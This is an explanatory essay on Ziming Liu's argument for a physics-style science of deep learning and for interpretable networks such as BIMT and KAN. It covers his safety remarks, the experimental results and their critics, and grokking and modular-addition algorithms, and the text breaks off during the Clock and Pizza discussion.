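# Ziming Liu's case for a science of deep learning and for neural networks built to be interpretable

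## What Liu argues and how it bears on AI safety

Ziming Liu (刘子鸣, born 1998) is a Chinese physicist who works on artificial intelligence. He argues that researchers should study neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, the way physicists study nature. He also argues that they should train or build some networks so that people can read what the networks have learned. Companies usually make networks larger until they perform well, and other researchers then try to find out how the networks work. In 2023 Liu gave AI safety as one reason to change this practice, but since then he has mostly given other reasons.

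According to his Tsinghua University staff profile, *Ziming LIU*, Liu received a bachelor's degree in physics from Peking University in 2020 and did a doctorate at MIT from 2021 to 2025. His supervisor was Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who had moved into AI research. In AIVO's *AI + Science*, an interview from soon after the doctorate, Liu said he chose his field because he was not clever enough for theoretical physics, too clumsy for experiments, and good with computers. He then held a postdoctoral post at Stanford in neuroscience and AI. He joined Tsinghua's College of AI in late April 2026, according to 新浪网's *用AI迭代AI* (2026), and soon afterwards founded a company, MetaCircle (元环智能), to build an AI system that designs other AI models.

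### Networks, weights and black boxes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable settings. Numbers go in (the pixels of a picture, codes for words) and numbers come out (a score for "cat", a probability for the next word). In between sit layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a number, called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a response function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. In the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the designer fixes the response function beforehand and training adjusts only the weights and constants. With one layer of neurons between input and output, an MLP is

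f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the constants, and σ is the response function. Liu's best-known invention, the Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN), changes this arrangement: Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *KAN*, replaced each weight with a curve that the network learns.

Training begins with random weights. The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody picks the final weights, so *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay, describes large language models as grown, like a bonsai or a sourdough starter.

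Researchers call the result a black box, a slightly misleading name because, as Liu (2026) points out in *What's the difference*, they can in principle observe every weight and every neuron throughout training. They lack a way to get from millions of numbers to a statement of what the network computes and why. Liu admitted to having "no clue" yet how to link the small scale to the large one, though he expects experiments to provide an answer.

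There are two ways to try to understand a neural network, and Liu has worked on both. Post-hoc interpretation tries to explain a network trained in the ordinary way, typically by breaking it down into components. The alternative is to make the network interpretable by design, choosing its architecture or training so that people can understand the result.

### The argument

Liu makes his case across a podcast, a talk, a thesis and several blog posts, starting with the question of trust. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Enlightening Artificial Intelligence with Science*, he describes the worry of people who use AI as "How can we trust systems we do not understand?" and clearly implies that we cannot, or not fully. He narrowed this considerably in an interview with AIVO, where he called black boxes "totally fine for some tasks" and unacceptable only where people care about what is happening behind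 the answer, as scientists do.

The next step in Liu's argument goes from trust to control, and it matters most for safety. He made it in a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*. When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked about Tegmark's change of field, Liu replied that Tegmark had decided to turn the group entirely to AI safety, and specifically to mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour). He said that people trained as physicists hold that "we need to first fully understand something" in order to control it fully. Liu was explaining Tegmark's decision, but he said "we", so it is fair to count the view as his own.

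If understanding is the goal, why don't networks come out understandable? Liu's answer in the same interview is that ordinary training gives them no incentive to. He compared them with brains. A long nerve fibre costs energy to build and run, so evolution favoured brains whose neurons connect mostly to near neighbours, and such brains tend to divide into modules with separate jobs. An artificial network pays nothing for a tangle. Two networks with equally accurate answers have the same loss, however unreadable one of them is. So, Liu concluded, training should supply the missing incentive. In general form:

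total loss = prediction loss + λ × (penalty for being hard to read)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for readability, a trade-off Liu acknowledged openly. A stronger penalty leaves fewer connections and usually a worse fit, and no setting is best for every purpose.

The weak point of this step is the penalty, because no one has a formula for how understandable a network is to a person. Training has to penalize something measurable as a proxy. Liu's method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), penalizes long connections. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "a little bit worried that locality is not exactly modularity", and modularity is also only a proxy for being understandable.

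Besides redesigning networks, Liu proposes in the thesis to explain how existing ones work by using deliberately simplified models. His main example is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Liu treats grokking as a phase, like ice or steam, that appears only at certain training settings.

In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) argues that the success of scaling has kept the field from doing more of this work. He writes that physics changes the world by understanding it first, whereas AI research aims to change the world directly, and the reliable gains from larger models let researchers skip the understanding. He calls the result "cognitive debt" and says that the field will inevitably have to repay it. This claim is the least supported part of his case. He does not say what repayment would involve,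 and moves straight on to academic publishing, which he thinks discourages people from simply recording what networks do. He does not mention accidents or loss of control, which readers familiar with AI safety may associate with the phrase. In *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, he does name a limit to scaling, which is a shortage of energy and data.

### What Liu has said about safety

Liu's explicit remarks on safety come mainly from 2023. Near the end of the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz asked whether tension between the United States and China mattered to him personally. Liu answered, "I think I agree with Max [Tegmark] on this point." He called extinction risk a common threat to all human beings and said that if people see AI in this way, no one can survive without collaborating, so the danger could bring the two countries together on AI safety. He thought collaboration was right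 and opposition wrong. He gave no probability or date for extinction and did not explain how AI might cause it. His agreement with Tegmark was on this one point and doesn't show that he shares Tegmark's other positions.

In slides from a physics seminar in June 2023, *How can human scientists survive, in the time of AI?*, Liu (2023) sorted scientists' attitudes to AI into six camps, warning that the opinions might be highly speculative. The "self-rescuers" worry about safety and study interpretability in order to "better understand and finally control AI". The other camps collaborate with AI, improve it with tools from science, reject it, worship it, or hope to become it. Liu placed himself in three camps: collaborating, improving and self-rescue. Under self-rescue he listed his work on grokking, on how skills accumulate as networks grow, and on BIMT.

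Two years later, the abstract of Liu's thesis puts the same projects under different headings, with BIMT as an example of building white boxes with science and grokking as an example of opening black boxes. Trust remains a motive, but extinction and the control of AI systems do not. Liu also explained his change of direction differently. In 2023 he said the group had moved because of safety, but he later told AIVO that he and Tegmark had moved from applying AI to physics towards studying AI itself because there was more left to do in AI than in physics. Both reasons can be true. In the AIVO interview, he described his goal as making scientific discoveries easier.

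Liu's motives became more practical still in 2026. In his February post *When should I use physics of AI?*, he says the ultimate aims are to tune the settings of training runs and design new models. He answers the title's question with "When it works." In July he spoke on a panel at the World AI Conference, as 邢 (2026) reported in *不走寻常路的年轻人，凭什么定义下一代AI？*. He compared current AI to a black box that gets its results by brute force from masses of data, and said his team wanted AI to grasp the laws behind science and to join neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He also hoped that AI would become a real researcher that finds new models itself instead of relying on people to supply new algorithms. He does not mention safety in the reported remarks.

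MetaCircle is an attempt to build that researcher. In an interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, published in October as 网易's *拿下两轮数亿元融资，清华博导刘子鸣要造能自己设计模型的「元模型」* (2026), Liu said he had always wanted to write down the Newton's equations behind AI and find something interpretable. The company's "meta-model" takes a network's blueprint as input and predicts how training would go. Liu got the idea from an experiment on himself. For nearly two months, he guessed a model's training curve each day before running it, and around the fiftieth day he found that he could predict the curves.

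This is in tension with Liu's 2023 argument. Liu calls the meta-model an "intuition machine" and says this intuition cannot be put into words. Most people would call a machine that predicts well but cannot give reasons a black box. It might be easier to interpret than most, since its technical core is KAN, according to 雷峰网's *独家丨元环智能获数亿元融资*. But the plan also has a machine design networks, so anyone who thinks full control requires full understanding should want to know whether people will understand those designs.

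In his later statements, Liu no longer emphasizes what he said in 2023, but this isn't a retraction, and he may well still believe it in 2026. His interviewers also had different interests. Labenz introduced him as a physicist turned AI safety researcher and asked about safety, while the later interviewers wanted to hear about science and funding.

### From understanding to control

People clearly don't need full understanding to control something in everyday cases. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without genetics, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. People can also restrain a system from outside by limiting what it has access to, checking its outputs or switching it off, and they can prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain bounds without knowing what the network has learned. At the end of the podcast, Labenz himself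 said only that understanding is "usually" a precondition for control, which is easier to defend.

But Liu said "fully", and that matters because tests only show how a network behaves on the cases somebody tried. One of the networks in the podcast had learned a formula from inputs between −1 and 1, and Labenz asked what would happen outside that range. Liu had not checked but expected it to fail. Someone who knew what the network computed could work out where and how it would fail without having to see it happen. This is a real advantage for a system that will be used in situations nobody has tested. I think the best version of Liu's claim is that understanding a network gives us assurance about cases we haven't tested, but it does not follow that the understanding has to be complete.

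Understanding a system is not always enough to control it. Astronomers understand the orbits of the planets but cannot change them. Networks are a more favourable case, because anyone who holds the weights can change them. Liu's thesis, for example, reports that grokking "can be controlled and eliminated" once one knows which settings produce it. But the meaning of "control" has shifted. In 2023 it meant keeping AI systems from harming people. In the thesis it means choosing how a small network's training unfolds, and on the page for Liu's laboratory, Tsinghua University's *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group*, it means command over the parts of the training process, such as data and optimisation. Success at controlling training is useful, but it is only indirect evidence about whether AI systems can be kept from harming people. However well a network is understood, its owner can also still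 use it to do harm.

A readable network would help an overseer in two specific ways. First, the overseer would know where to look. When Liu used BIMT on a task about permutations (ways of reordering objects), exactly nine neurons stayed active, matching the nine-dimensional structure that the mathematics of the task predicts. With other methods, he told The Cognitive Revolution, a researcher has no idea at first where to search. Second, experiments would be easier to run. One classifier ended up with about seven connections that mattered, so a researcher could disable each in turn and watch the effect. In the networks that had learned formulas, Liu also confirmed that the connections too faint to see in his diagrams were idle by setting them to zero, which left the output unchanged.

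Yet a network can be small and fully visible and still be hard to understand. Labenz had in front of him a network that used five active neurons to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄), and he confessed that he could not see how it did so. Liu could explain the squaring, but only with some calculus. Two neurons with a smooth response function σ can combine so that their straight-line parts cancel and the curved parts remain, as in

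σ(c + x) + σ(c − x) ≈ 2σ(c) + σ″(c)x²

for small x, where σ″(c) measures how sharply σ bends at c. Liu said he had not thought of this trick himself before he found it in the network. If five neurons take a physicist and a Taylor expansion, "readable" has to mean readable by experts with time to spare.

Experts can also think they understand a network when they don't. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and collaborators had described one procedure that networks use for modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Liu and his colleagues then found that some networks use a different procedure, and that the measurement Nanda's group had used could not distinguish the two. An overseer relying on that measurement could have had the wrong explanation without knowing it.

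The most telling case came up during the podcast. A BIMT network for modular addition had split into three parallel parts, each of them fallible, and Liu described the final answer as a majority vote. Labenz took this literally and reasoned that removing one part should leave two voters who at worst disagree, but the results showed far more damage than that. Liu agreed that voting was "more like a metaphor". He said that the parts had developed together in training, that their outputs add up, and that he had not yet worked out the details. So the explanation had failed to predict the effect of an intervention, which is what an overseer would need it for. But Labenz, the podcast's host, found the fault in a few minutes with a diagram, which would hardly have been possible with an ordinary tangled network.

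## Two designs meant to be readable: BIMT and KAN

The network with the three "voters" came from BIMT, the earlier of Liu's two designs. BIMT keeps the ordinary MLP but changes its training, while KAN, which followed a year later, changes the network itself. Liu hopes that training will remove most of the connections in both kinds of network and that a person will be able to read the rest.

### BIMT: charging for long connections

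In an ordinary MLP, a neuron's position within its layer means nothing, so no connection is longer than another. To imitate the cost of long nerve fibres in a brain, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every artificial neuron a location, as if drawing the network on paper, and added a charge for wiring to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over all connections of d × |w|)

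Here w is a connection's weight, d is the distance between the two neurons it joins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also has a small penalty on the constants. Two connections of weight 0.5, one of length 1 and the other of length 4, add 0.5 and 2 to the sum. If λ is 0.01, the short connection is worth keeping when it lowers the prediction error by more than 0.005, but the long one has to lower it by more than 0.02. If all the lengths were equal, this would be L1 regularization, a standard way of reducing the number of connections in a network.

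Gradient descent alone has trouble with this because a useful neuron may end up on the wrong side of its layer, far from the neurons it works with, and small changes to the weights may not move it. So every couple of hundred steps, the algorithm tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, and keeps a swap if it shortens the wiring. Each neuron takes all its incoming and outgoing weights with it. The next layer only adds up what it receives, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so the network computes the same function as before.

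The clearest result comes from a task with four inputs and two unrelated outputs, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. The network split into two parallel parts, one for each output, although nothing in the training specified that the outputs were unrelated. The error rose from 0.0058 without BIMT to 0.0074 with it. Liu and colleagues say that BIMT reduced performance modestly or not at all across their eight tasks. That is fair for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and for three tasks where it stayed at 100%. It is a bit generous for the formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), where the error grew about tenfold, though it remained small.

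The network with three parallel voting modules had learned addition modulo 59. In two of the modules the numbers lay around a circle, and in the third they formed a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Labenz found these figures hard to reconcile with a majority vote.

In the permutation task, the network had to predict the result of doing one reordering of four objects after another. Mathematicians can represent each of the 24 possible reorderings as a 3 × 3 table of numbers, so nine active neurons were expected, and the trained network had nine. But they did not correspond to the table's nine entries. The best linear transformation of the neurons into the entries, from 100 random starts, still had a relative squared error of 0.56, where zero would be a perfect match. One neuron records only whether a reordering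 is even or odd, and by a standard result in group theory no weighted sum of the nine entries can do that. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network combines several representations.

Liu and his co-authors report other limits. Adding random noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights noticeably changed the final modular-addition network, although most modules stayed in place. Other random seeds gave quite different diagrams with a few common features, such as a usually odd number of modules. An explanation based on one diagram is therefore partly specific to one training run. They also applied BIMT to a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models), but had to remove layer normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, because it works against sparsity. They ran every experiment on a laptop-class processor in two hours or less,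 and they say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) independently tested whether BIMT helps software, and not just people, find a circuit, the part of a network that does a particular job. The job was detecting closed loops in handwritten digits. The software ran the network on an 8 and on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loop. It then copied neuron values one at a time from the first run into the second to see which moved the output towards the answer for an 8. Nainani trained five versions of the network, from an ordinary one to full BIMT, and reports that the software found better circuits with BIMT and found them faster.

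This is encouraging, but it comes from one small MLP on one easy dataset. Nainani counts a circuit as better if it has fewer connections, and BIMT's penalty removes connections by design, so BIMT had an advantage on that measure. The speed result is more interesting, since a quick automated search would matter most in networks too big to draw.

### KAN: curves in place of weights

KAN starts from a theorem that the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, can be written as

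f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n,

where every φ and every Φ is a function of a single variable. For two inputs, that means ten inner curves and five outer ones, joined only by addition. This sounds like wonderful news for machine learning, because curves of one variable are easy to learn and easy to plot. The catch is that the theorem allows the curves to be extremely jagged, even fractal, and researchers had mostly written it off as useless in practice.

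Liu and colleagues were more optimistic in the KAN paper, arguing that most functions in science are smooth and built from simpler pieces. So they kept the theorem's idea of adding up curves but replaced its fixed two-layer shape with any number of layers of any width. The theorem inspired this design but does not cover the deeper networks, so it doesn't guarantee that they work.

In a KAN, each connection carries a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …, and gradient descent adjusts the c's much as it adjusts weights in an MLP. Each connection also has a simple fixed curve with an adjustable weight, which helps training. The nodes only add their inputs. To make a curve more precise, the user can divide it into more pieces without retraining the network from scratch.

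Multiplication shows how this works. The example comes from Liu's 2024 blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, and concerns Hooke's law for springs, F = kx. Nodes can't multiply, but

kx = ((k + x)² − k² − x²) / 2

needs only sums and curves of one variable. It fits a KAN of shape [2,2,1], meaning two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. The two connections into the first hidden node are straight lines, so the node holds k + x. The two into the second are parabolas, so it holds k² + x². The last two connections turn the first node's value u into u²/2 and the second node's value v into −v/2, and the output node adds these. With k = 3 and x = 4, the hidden nodes hold 7 and 25, and the output is (49 − 25)/2 = 12.

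People don't usually know the right shape in advance, so Liu and colleagues start with a network that is too big and shrink it. Their example is data from exp(sin(πx) + y²):

1. Train a [2,5,1] network with a penalty on the average size of each curve, and another that favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.
2. Prune the nodes that contribute little. Four of the five hidden nodes go, which leaves a [2,1,1] network.
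3. Look at the remaining curves and replace each with a known function, here a sine, a square and an exponential. If the user can't guess, the software suggests candidates.
4. Train again to fit the remaining constants, and print the formula.

The result was e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is correct. Symbolic regression, the usual way to search for formulas, can solve this one too. But according to the KAN paper, it tends either to succeed or to fail without producing anything useful, whereas a half-understood KAN still has curves that a person can look at.

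### The accuracy results

According to a theorem by Liu and colleagues, if a function can be built from smooth curves in the way a KAN needs, the error with cubic splines should fall as the fourth power of the number of pieces in each curve, however many inputs there are. Doubling the pieces would cut the error to about one-sixteenth. In one simple test, they measured a rate closer to the third power. KANs were more accurate than MLPs of similar size on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, many of which oscillate. On a set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the two types of network were about equally accurate on average.

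In the most striking comparison, solving a differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had a hundredth of the squared error of an MLP with about 10,000. The KAN paper acknowledges that this comparison may be unfair to MLPs, since the true solution was a neat formula.

In knot theory, Google DeepMind had earlier trained an MLP to predict a property of knots called the signature from 17 other measurements, and got 78.0% accuracy with about 300,000 parameters. A KAN with about 200 parameters got 81.6%. Its diagram also made it easy to see which inputs mattered, and a KAN using only the top three still got 78.2%. But Liu and colleagues later added a note that a laboratory at Georgia Tech had reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters. So the difference in size had little to do with KANs; DeepMind's network was far bigger than the problem required. Liu and colleagues also let KANs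 look for relations among all 18 quantities without choosing one to predict, and the KANs found three, all already known.

The first KANs typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters. Liu and his coauthors called this an engineering problem and admitted that they hadn't tried hard to solve it.

### What the follow-up added

Liu's team returned to multiplication in the follow-up, *KAN 2.0* (2024), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025. A KAN trained to multiply two numbers had used a different identity, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and *KAN 2.0* says that working this out took "some consideration." Since even a network for this simple task was not easy to read, the team added nodes that multiply. The new network used one such node and straight lines for everything else.

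They also wrote a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN, which the user can train further on data. Another tool draws any network's function, including an MLP's, as a tree showing which variables combine first. Users can save a network, try a hypothesis, and return to the saved version. For the formula m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), which gives the mass of a moving object in relativity, a KAN used both v/c and 1/√(1 − v²/c²). After retraining, the error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the second removed and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with the first removed, so the second was the one to keep.

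KANs did poorly in some tests. On a problem about black holes with a single input, where Liu and his coauthors expected splines to win, an MLP reached a loss of 10⁻⁸ while the KAN got stuck at 10⁻³. The KAN reached 10⁻¹⁵, but only after they trained it to copy the MLP's solution. In another test, they gave a KAN the textbook law for small deformations of an elastic material and asked it to learn the law for larger ones. For one component of the stress, starting from the textbook law made the result worse. That KAN never got far from the law it was given, while one that started from random values found almost exactly the right formula. Liu and his coauthors acknowledge that their own knowledge of the answers influenced these rediscoveries. They make the more modest and believable claim that the tools make it easy to test a scientist's guesses.

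### KANs against MLPs of equal size or cost

A connection in a KAN has many more parameters and takes much more computation than one in an MLP, so comparing networks of the same shape would be misleading. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN connection with a cubic spline in five pieces has 11 parameters and takes about 260 arithmetic operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an MLP. The paper compares the two kinds of network at equal parameter counts and at equal computation.

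MLPs did better on six of eight standard machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs kept a clear lead only on symbolic formulas, where they won on seven of eight with the same number of parameters. That lead mostly disappeared when both used the same amount of computation. The KAN paper had also suggested, based on a toy curve with five peaks, that KANs are less prone to forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones. Yu and colleagues tested this by teaching both types of network handwritten digits in three batches. After the third batch, the KANs got none of the digits from the first two right, while the MLPs still got roughly half to three-quarters.

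In their most useful experiment, Yu and colleagues put splines into an MLP, which then matched or beat the KAN on all the symbolic formulas. This suggests that KANs owe their accuracy on formulas to having adjustable curves rather than to having a separate curve on every connection. The reason to prefer a KAN to an MLP with splines would then be that the KAN is easier to read, which they did not measure.

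Tests from 2026 are kinder to KANs, though they don't show a general advantage in accuracy:

- In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, which was much smaller and faster to train. When the researchers cut the MLPs down to a comparable size, the best were those that kept 11 hidden layers.
- *Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Grad-Shafranov Tokamak Equilibria* (2026), on plasma in fusion reactors, matched the number of parameters. The KAN improved faster in the first stage of training, but a deeper MLP satisfied the physical equation better in the second, and the KAN used more computing time overall.
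- For radio receivers, *Common-Loss Parameter-Efficiency Analysis of MLP and KAN Neural Receivers for Digital Communications* (2026) fixed the performance instead of the size. A compact KAN made nearly as few errors as the MLP with substantially fewer parameters.

*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) is the most informative of the recent tests because it helps explain why the others disagree. The networks had to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a field. The KAN reached an energy 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than that of an MLP with default settings. Once the researchers gave the MLP a better response function and learning rate, the gap shrank to less than 10⁻⁴, and which network was ahead depended on whether they measured training in passes through the data or in seconds. They still recommend KANs as the safer default for this problem. But a published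 win for KANs may partly reflect a badly tuned MLP, so it is worth checking how the MLP was tuned before accepting the result.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect a huge gap between KANs and MLPs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) proves that an MLP with a suitable response function can reproduce any spline KAN exactly, and that its parameter count need only grow as the square of the KAN's, up to a constant factor. That can still be a large increase, since a KAN with 200 parameters might need an MLP with tens of thousands. Liu had answered this kind of argument in his 2024 post, where he wrote that people and cups are both made of atoms, but nobody thinks that makes them the same. Two networks that can express the same functions may still differ in how easily they train and how easily people can read them. He is right, but this means that somebody has to show the difference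 in readability directly.

### Readable only when small?

Critics can object that a KAN is readable only if it is small and the task has a compact formula behind it. Liu's own papers give this objection considerable support. *KAN 2.0* concedes that people may understand each curve in a larger KAN and still struggle to follow what the curves do together, so a KAN "may only remain interpretable" at a fairly small scale.

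A KAN may fail to recover a law even when the law is a short formula. One test in the KAN paper concerned the boundary between two kinds of electron state in a model material. The true boundary is E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0. The automatic route from KAN to formula was 97.1% accurate, but it produced sines inside sines, arctangents and more than twenty fitted constants. A user who correctly guessed that cosh was involved got a shorter formula, but still not the true law. Small networks can also be hard to interpret. For adding velocities in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), a KAN designed by hand had five layers, but training found one with two. The smaller network corresponds to tanh(artanh u + artanh v), a trick that physicists know as rapidity. The result is elegant to readers who already know about rapidity, but the paper warns that such compression may make networks harder to interpret.

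Liu has two replies. The first is that understanding doesn't always require a formula. According to *KAN 2.0*, it can be enough to know which inputs matter or which ones act together, especially in chemistry and biology, where short equations are rare. In the knot example, finding the three important measurements out of 17 was useful before anyone had a formula. This reply answers the objection's point about compact formulas, but not its point about size.

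The other reply, in *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, is that no model suits every task. Liu calls KANs reductionist because they have complicated parts, the curves, which he hopes will combine in simple ways after pruning. MLPs are holist, with simple parts and complicated connections, and their abilities come from all the neurons together. People write most science in a reductionist way, so he expects KANs to suit science. But he adds that "there must be something KANs are not good at" and that MLPs have proved effective for vision and language. This is sensible advice on choosing a model, and it fits what Yu and colleagues found. It also greatly narrows the case for KANs, because nobody has a short formula for recognizing a face or continuing a sentence, and those are the tasks for which people most need help seeing what a network has learned.

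## Studying networks as physicists study nature, and how this differs from interpreting frontier models

Liu also proposes looking for regularities in how neural networks behave, as a physicist would. He calls this programme the physics of AI and set it out in blog posts between December 2025 and February 2026. A network that recognizes faces may have such regularities even if nobody can ever read it the way Liu hopes to read a small KAN.

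### Recording before explaining

Liu (2026), in *Physics of AI*, reduces the programme to asking what models, on what data, show what phenomena. He considers explaining why a "bonus". He counts the architecture, training method and loss function as part of the model to give equal attention to data and phenomena, which he thinks the field overlooks.

Liu compares the study of AI with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler used those records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu puts AI at Tycho's stage and calls even its observations primitive, because most researchers track only a handful of performance scores. He thinks it is too early to talk about a Newtonian mechanics of AI.

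Liu mostly blames academic publishing. A paper without a performance gain needs a good story, which means the phenomenon it reports must appear in many settings or be very surprising. Liu says he spends far too much time packaging his work this way and throws away observations he can't package. He wants researchers to publish such observations anyway, ideally from experiments anyone can repeat with one code notebook and an ordinary processor. One person might post a phenomenon, a second might connect it to another phenomenon, and a third might work out some theory.

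This approach could easily produce a collection of unrelated findings, so Liu's standard for understanding matters. He checks whether his predictions broadly match new experiments. He accepts a matching trend when he feels lazy and wants the numbers to agree when he feels obsessive. His 2023 slides, *What does a good ML theory look like?*, give a stricter test: a good theory correctly predicts something very unlikely under older theories.

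### What Liu means by a toy model

Physicists often study a system much simpler than the one they care about. The Ising model, for example, reduces a magnet to atoms that affect only their neighbours, yet it reproduces the sudden loss of magnetism above a critical temperature. In AI, as Liu explains in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), researchers can simplify two things independently, the network and the data, which gives four combinations:

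| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple data** | Most machine-learning theory, where proofs need strong assumptions | Real language-model designs trained on artificial, controlled tasks |
| **Complex data** | Traditional science, where a simple model has to account for messy observations | Mainstream AI |

Liu calls everything except mainstream AI a toy model. Simple networks trained on complex data can help test a hypothesis. For example, if a network with a built-in symmetry fits the data well, the data probably have that symmetry.

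Liu's plan starts with simple networks on simple data, where he wants to catalogue what the basic parts do in training. Once researchers understand the parts, he expects complex networks on simple data to be "almost trivial". Real data comes last, and he considers it the hardest step because it requires expertise in whatever the data describe. The middle stage looks harder than he suggests. His own work on modular addition found that even a one-layer network can change how it solves a problem when the relative strength of its parts changes.

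### Grokking and the weight-decay rule

Modular addition is also the setting for Liu's best example of the method. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, but usually at a prime number such as 113 instead of 12. With 113, there are 12,769 possible sums, and researchers train the network on a fraction of them. In *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, his 2023 account of this work, Liu describes a network that fitted its training sums after about 50 to 100 steps but got the unseen sums right only after about 5,000 to 10,000. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

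Liu looked for one quantity that might explain the delay and chose the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm rose while the network memorized and fell when the network began to succeed on unseen sums. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) then trained networks with the norm held at different values. The training loss stayed near zero above some value w_c, but the loss on unseen examples was lowest around w_c and rose on either side. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples and still fail on new ones.

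Once such a network has fitted its examples, the prediction error gives gradient descent almost nothing to correct. The main force left is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the norm w shrinks at rate γ, then

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀e^(−γt),

where w₀ is the norm after memorization. The network reaches w_c when

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

If the norm has to fall from 100 to 10, the wait is ln(10)/γ. That is about 2,300 steps when γ = 0.001 per step, and doubling γ to 0.002 halves the wait to about 1,150. Liu compares this to a traveller covering a fixed distance in half the time by going twice as fast. The derivation assumes that the norm starts above w_c and that only weight decay changes it.

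Liu and his co-authors tested the rule in three settings. In the simplest, a small MLP learned to imitate another MLP of the same shape from 100 examples, starting from weights twice the usual size. As they varied the weight decay from 0.03 to 1, the time to fit the training examples didn't change, but the time to succeed on new ones was inversely proportional to the weight decay. For a one-layer transformer doing modular addition, the rule held over roughly two orders of magnitude, although some random starting points consistently took longer than others.

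The rule held less well for handwritten digits. Getting grokking at all required cutting the training set to 1,000 images and starting with weights nine times the usual size. Even then, the rule worked only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the networks succeeded sooner than predicted, perhaps because something else in training also favoured simpler solutions.

*Omnigrok* also uses the theory to eliminate grokking. When the modular-addition transformer started at 0.8 times its usual norm and stayed there, accuracy on training and unseen sums rose almost together. This is better evidence for the theory than a good fit to a curve, because it comes from changing the supposed cause. The inverse rule was a somewhat less risky prediction than Liu suggests when he says it sounded "too good to be true", since *Omnigrok* cites earlier researchers who had found that the time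 to reach the best test performance was inversely proportional to weight decay.

Later work supports part of Liu's explanation. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) let small networks train freely on modular addition and found that they grokked at nearly the same norm each time, as Liu's picture suggests. When the researchers instead held the norm at different fixed multiples of that value throughout training, the networks still grokked, but took longer at higher norms. According to their fitted formula, raising the norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubles the wait. So the norm affects the timing, but it doesn't have to fall to w_c before a network can generalize.

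Truong and colleagues also list several papers that dispute the importance of the norm, including one that reports grokking without weight decay while the norm rose. The effect they report themselves changes when the network has layer normalization, which is standard in language models, because the size of the weights then has less influence on what the network computes. Liu's rule is good physics for a particular kind of small network, and researchers are still finding out where it fails.

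### Clocks and pizzas

The weight-decay rule predicts when a network will learn modular addition, but not how the network will compute it. Nanda's group had described a procedure in which the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm and called the procedure they had found in other networks Pizza.

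A Pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two numbers it is adding. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, which also add up to 4. The sum of 7 and 9 wraps round to 4 too, and their midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, on the same straight line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in.

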